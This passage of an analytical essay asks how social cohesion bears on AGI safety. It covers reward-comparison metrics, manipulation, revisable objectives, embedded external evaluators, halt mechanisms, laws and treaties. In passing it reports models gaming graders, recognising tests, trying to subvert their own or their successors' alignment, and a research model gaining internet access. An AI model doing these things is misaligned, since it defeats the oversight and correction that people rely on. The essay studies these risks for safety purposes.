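This distance is 0 for objectives that always recommend the same behaviour, about 0.71 for unrelated ones, and 1 for opposites. When the rewards depend only on the outcome, the plain correlation between the scores is enough, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows.

In an invented example that applies this to Kamyshev's comparison, three kinds of visit to a website are equally common. One company rewards its algorithm for every minute a visitor stays, and another takes off a point for every minute.

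| Visit | Worth to the user | Score for staying | Score for leaving quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks something up | 1 | 5 | −5 |
| Catches up with a friend | 2 | 30 | −30 |
| Quarrels with strangers | 0 | 55 | −55 |

Rewarding staying has a correlation of −0.5 with what the visits are worth, and rewarding leaving quickly has a correlation of 0.5, so their distances from the true values are 0.87 and 0.50. Kamyshev's intuition is right in this case, but rewarding quick exits still differs from the true values because it penalizes time spent with a friend. A survey that scored the visits 6, 8 and 4 would have a distance of 0, since those scores are the true values doubled with 4 added.

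The result depends heavily on which situations the researchers include. If they leave out the quarrels, the distance for staying falls to 0 and the distance for leaving quickly rises to 1. A company that tested its metric before the quarrels began would have thought it perfect. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering every plausible situation. If the coverage is good enough, a small distance guarantees that an AI pursuing the learned objective will do nearly as well on the true objective as one pursuing it directly, even in environments where it hasn't been tested.

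Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, found a weakness in this guarantee, which is that EPIC measures the possible loss against the overall size of the rewards instead of against what the AI can actually achieve. Suppose two objectives both give 100 points to something that cannot happen. Only A and B can happen, and the true objective gives them 1 and 0 while the learned one gives them 0 and 1. If all three events count equally, the EPIC distance is about 0.009, although the AI will do the opposite of what people want. (EPIC allows for impossible events on purpose, because they may become possible later.)

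STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) takes account of what can follow from each action, so it would put these two objectives as far apart as possible. In its simplest form, the calculation goes like this:

1. Adjust each reward function so that differences with no effect on behaviour disappear.
2. Divide it by its own size, so that multiplying all the rewards makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

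Skalse and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss is small if and only if the STARC distance is small. Any other distance with this property must agree with STARC up to constant factors. They also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC.

The proofs cover only environments with a finite number of states and actions. In a simulated robot arm, where movement is continuous, the method ranked four objectives correctly by their distance from the true one. But it gave a distance of 0.90 to an objective equivalent to the true one, which should have scored 0, and 1.71 to the exact opposite of the true one.

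A larger problem is that someone has to know the true objective, and nobody has a list of true rewards for everything an AGI might do. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances particularly for data that include the true rewards. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC in test environments where the reward is known.

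As a substitute, Gleave and colleagues suggest training several reward models on different data or by different methods and seeing which ones end up close together. A large cluster is more likely to be right. In a united society, though, models trained on different people's ratings would form one tight cluster even if everyone shared a mistake.

Agreement therefore makes the ratings more consistent but doesn't show how far they are from the truth. Distance measurements would be more useful in a divided society, where researchers could train one model for each faction to find out how far apart the factions are. Even a perfect objective would not be enough, because models sometimes pursue something else, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

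### Resisting manipulation

Kamyshev brings up decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, when discussing spam filters, which have to work while people constantly try to fool them. An AGI would face the same problem with higher stakes. Someone could threaten it, bribe it or feed it false information.

A small example shows why the right response isn't obvious. Blackmailers demand $10 from an AI system and threaten to do $100 of damage if it refuses. If it always pays, it loses $10 to every blackmailer. If it always refuses, blackmailers who know this have no reason to bother, but a fraction *q* of them will make the threat anyway and carry it out. Refusing is better when

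100q < 10, which means q < 10%.

A united society would contain fewer blackmailers, which would help no matter what the AI did. But the AI would still need to know *q* for those who remained, and *q* could be high if only fanatics were left. People abroad could also make threats.

The AI itself may also be the manipulator. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for as training goes on. A model can exploit such a grader just as a spammer can exploit a spam filter, and goodwill among people does not fix this. No general solution exists for either problem.

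### What does a social harm cost?

Economists call a cost that falls on other people an *externality*, and the usual remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. Kamyshev thinks the benefits of AI are concentrated in AI companies, while everyone else shares the costs, such as wasted attention and lost trust. He suggests borrowing from the laws on fraud and misleading advertising, and perhaps creating a right not to be "nudged" too hard.

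Cohesion could partly replace such a tax. Suppose a company earns $100 million from one feed and could earn $80 million from a less harmful one. If it cared about the public as much as about itself, it would switch without a tax whenever the first feed did at least $20 million more harm. But it would have to know how much more harm the first feed did. If estimates ranged from $5 million to $200 million, even a company that cared about the public could choose wrongly.

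Nobody has good estimates of how much harm polarization does. Some experiments have measured how much a feed polarizes people, but there is no agreed way to convert a degree of warmth towards the other party into money. Cohesion could replace the tax, but a united society would still need to measure the harm.

### Being able to change the objective

People in a united society can all agree and still be wrong, and they will sometimes realize it later, so they need to be able to change an AGI's objective after switching it on. This is why researchers want AI that accepts correction. Benjamin Todd writes in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that losing control of a sufficiently powerful AI is a mistake people can make only once.

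Revision is also risky, because someone might replace a good objective with a bad one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the original objective is good. If it is bad, people notice and fix it with probability *d*. If it is good, someone spoils it with probability *c*. An objective that people can revise ends up good with probability

0.9 × (1 − c) + 0.1 × d,

which is better than the 90% they would get from a permanent one when d > 9c.

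If *c* is 5%, revision is worth allowing only if *d*, the share of mistakes people catch, is at least 45%. Cohesion should reduce *c*, since fewer people would want to hijack the AI, but research on groupthink suggests it might also reduce *d*. A society that reduced *c* to 1% and *d* to 5% would do slightly better with a permanent objective than with a revisable one, but only because it caught so few of its mistakes.

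The threshold also rises with confidence. If people are 99% sure that their objective is good, they will want to allow revision only if d > 99c. Unanimity tends to make people confident, and an overconfident society might lock in its objective for reasons that seemed sensible at the time.

Developers can revise today's models fairly easily by retraining them or releasing new ones, but it is uncertain whether this will work with much stronger models. Apollo Research's current project at OpenAI is to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors.

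### Evaluators from outside the company

A developer with excellent intentions can still overlook a flaw. Suppose its own reviewers miss 20% of serious flaws. If outside evaluators also miss 20%, independently of the company, only 4% get past both. If the evaluators share the company's blind spots half the time, the figure is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%.

The outsiders have to think differently from the insiders, and they also need to see enough of the company's work. Evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and safety also depends heavily on the company's own procedures, which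 a test of the model doesn't examine. Models may also recognize when they are being tested.

Outside evaluators used to work under strict conditions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve what it published.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes a much freer arrangement. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customer data. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

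SE Gyges (2026) had already answered with a flat no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Anthropic could also take back any power METR has over it. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, which include the right to publish without a veto. That right is a real check, but Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

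OpenAI's scheme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, with access limited to an agreed scope. It may publicly explain the limits on its work, which should help outsiders judge how much to trust a clean report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI can remove confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask for delays. Its rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods concern the kind of problem that worries Gyges.

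NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the scheme falls far short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the scheme doesn't meet the pledge, but welcomes it because OpenAI acted voluntarily and chose credible partners.

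Cohesion would make employees more open with evaluators. But if the evaluators became close to the company, they might start to share its blind spots or hold back criticism to spare people's feelings. A united society would therefore need to keep its evaluators a little apart from everyone else, which may be difficult where everyone gets on.

### The power to stop

Evaluators are of limited use if nobody can act on what they find. Todd recommends agreeing in advance on *red lines*, behaviour that would trigger a planned response such as turning a model off. He worries that without them, people will get used to each new capability and never decide that it is time to object.

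OpenAI showed that a company can stop when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the controls OpenAI adopted. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

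Thirty-five seconds is fast enough for most purposes, but someone has to give the order first. If staff take two hours to notice a problem, the 35 seconds add only about half a percent to the time the model has had. The system also reaches only computers that OpenAI controls. Todd notes that nobody can currently track or quickly switch off all the computers an escaped AI might be using, although engineers could design chips that would allow it.

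OpenAI paused for eleven days while its competitors carried on, so a stop that short evidently doesn't require a united industry. A year-long stop probably would require either a united industry or a law, because few companies could risk falling that far behind. Cohesion could make a long stop possible and might make staff quicker to obey the order, but the switch would still have to exist before anyone needed it.

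### Limits on the people in charge

A united society would still need laws that restrain its leaders, even if people trust those leaders and see no need for such laws. Leaders change, and one with obedient AI might need only a few accomplices to stage a coup. Todd wants developers to design the most powerful models not to follow the commands of any single person, including the head of the company that made them. He also wants better tests for secret loyalties in models, and someone to track how companies use their best models internally.

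A united society would be well placed to pass such laws before any faction had much to lose. It would also have a strong reason to hurry. Ibn Khaldun thought group feeling lasted about three generations. An AGI could last much longer, so the laws would have to keep working after the trust that produced them was gone.

By December 2026 Congress had passed none of the proposed laws that would let the US government block a dangerous model. Companies have their own rules, but the people those rules are meant to restrain can usually rewrite them. A cohesive society would probably find good laws easier to pass but also see them as less urgent.

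### Agreements between states

If only one country is united, the others can still build a dangerous AGI. Countries have used inspections to restrain dangerous weapons, but nothing comparable exists yet for AI. Todd thinks a slowdown would have to include China and won't be practical unless governments can verify it. He also favours a "grand bargain" in which countries share the benefits of AI in return for not rushing ahead. He thinks even a year's delay could be valuable if it came just as AI was starting to speed up its own development.

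National unity could make a treaty harder to reach if a government achieves it by finding an external enemy. In *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 2/6*, Kamyshev expects some governments to try this, though he thinks it will fail in the West, where people will argue about the supposed enemy too.

Inspectors would still be useful in a united world. They would no longer have to catch cheats, but a laboratory can honestly misjudge how capable its model is, and inspectors who compare many laboratories would be better able to notice the mistake.

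### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would stay until there was both strong public buy-in and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably.

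The people who signed it are not a cohesive group. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Their agreement is what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. But they gave up little by signing, since few of them were building superintelligence.

Public buy-in is separate from cohesion. Supporters of two parties that detest each other could both back an AGI project, one because it might cure cancer and the other because it might beat China. Meanwhile, the Amish, who are about as cohesive as any community in America, would probably oppose the project.

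Still, buy-in depends on trust in institutions, which is one part of cohesion. Hardly anyone could check for themselves whether a superintelligence was safe, so most people would have to rely on scientists and regulators. Where few people trust the government, even an excellent safety case might not persuade the public.

A developer might also manufacture the buy-in it needed, at least temporarily, since a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot can shift opinion a great deal. Approval should therefore count only if people reached it without manipulation. Judging that requires an account of which changes to people are acceptable, and nobody has one yet. The statement also leaves open what share of the public would have to approve for buy-in to be "strong", and whether every country would have to agree.

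Scientific consensus has a similar weakness. Agreement among a thousand scientists is good evidence if they reached it separately, but it adds little to the opinion of a few colleagues if everyone else is deferring to them. Under the ban, researchers may also struggle to show that superintelligence is safe without building something close to it. Neither condition had been met by late 2026.

### What cohesion does for each condition

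| Condition | Position in late 2026 | Effect of cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| An account of acceptable changes to people | None that is widely accepted | Helps people apply one, but doesn't supply it |
| A way to compare objectives | Works when the true objective is known | Almost none |
| Models that pursue the objective they are given | Unreliable | None directly |
| Resistance to manipulation | Unsolved | Fewer human manipulators, but no protection from a manipulative AI |
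| Prices for social harms | Mostly missing | Can replace the penalty, but not the measurement |
| Objectives that people can revise | Possible now, uncertain for stronger AI | Makes hijacking less likely, but may hide mistakes |
| Outside evaluators | Voluntary schemes at Anthropic and OpenAI | Helps them get information, but may weaken their independence |
| Power to stop | OpenAI can halt its own jobs, but nobody can halt an escaped AI everywhere | Helps people agree to stop, but doesn't build the switch |
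| Legal limits on those in charge | Weak | Makes laws easier to pass, but seem less urgent |
| Verifiable agreements between states | None with inspections | Helps if it crosses borders, and may hurt if it doesn't |
| Scientific consensus on safety | Absent | Almost none, and may make a false consensus likelier |
| Public buy-in | Not established | Helps, mainly through trust in institutions |
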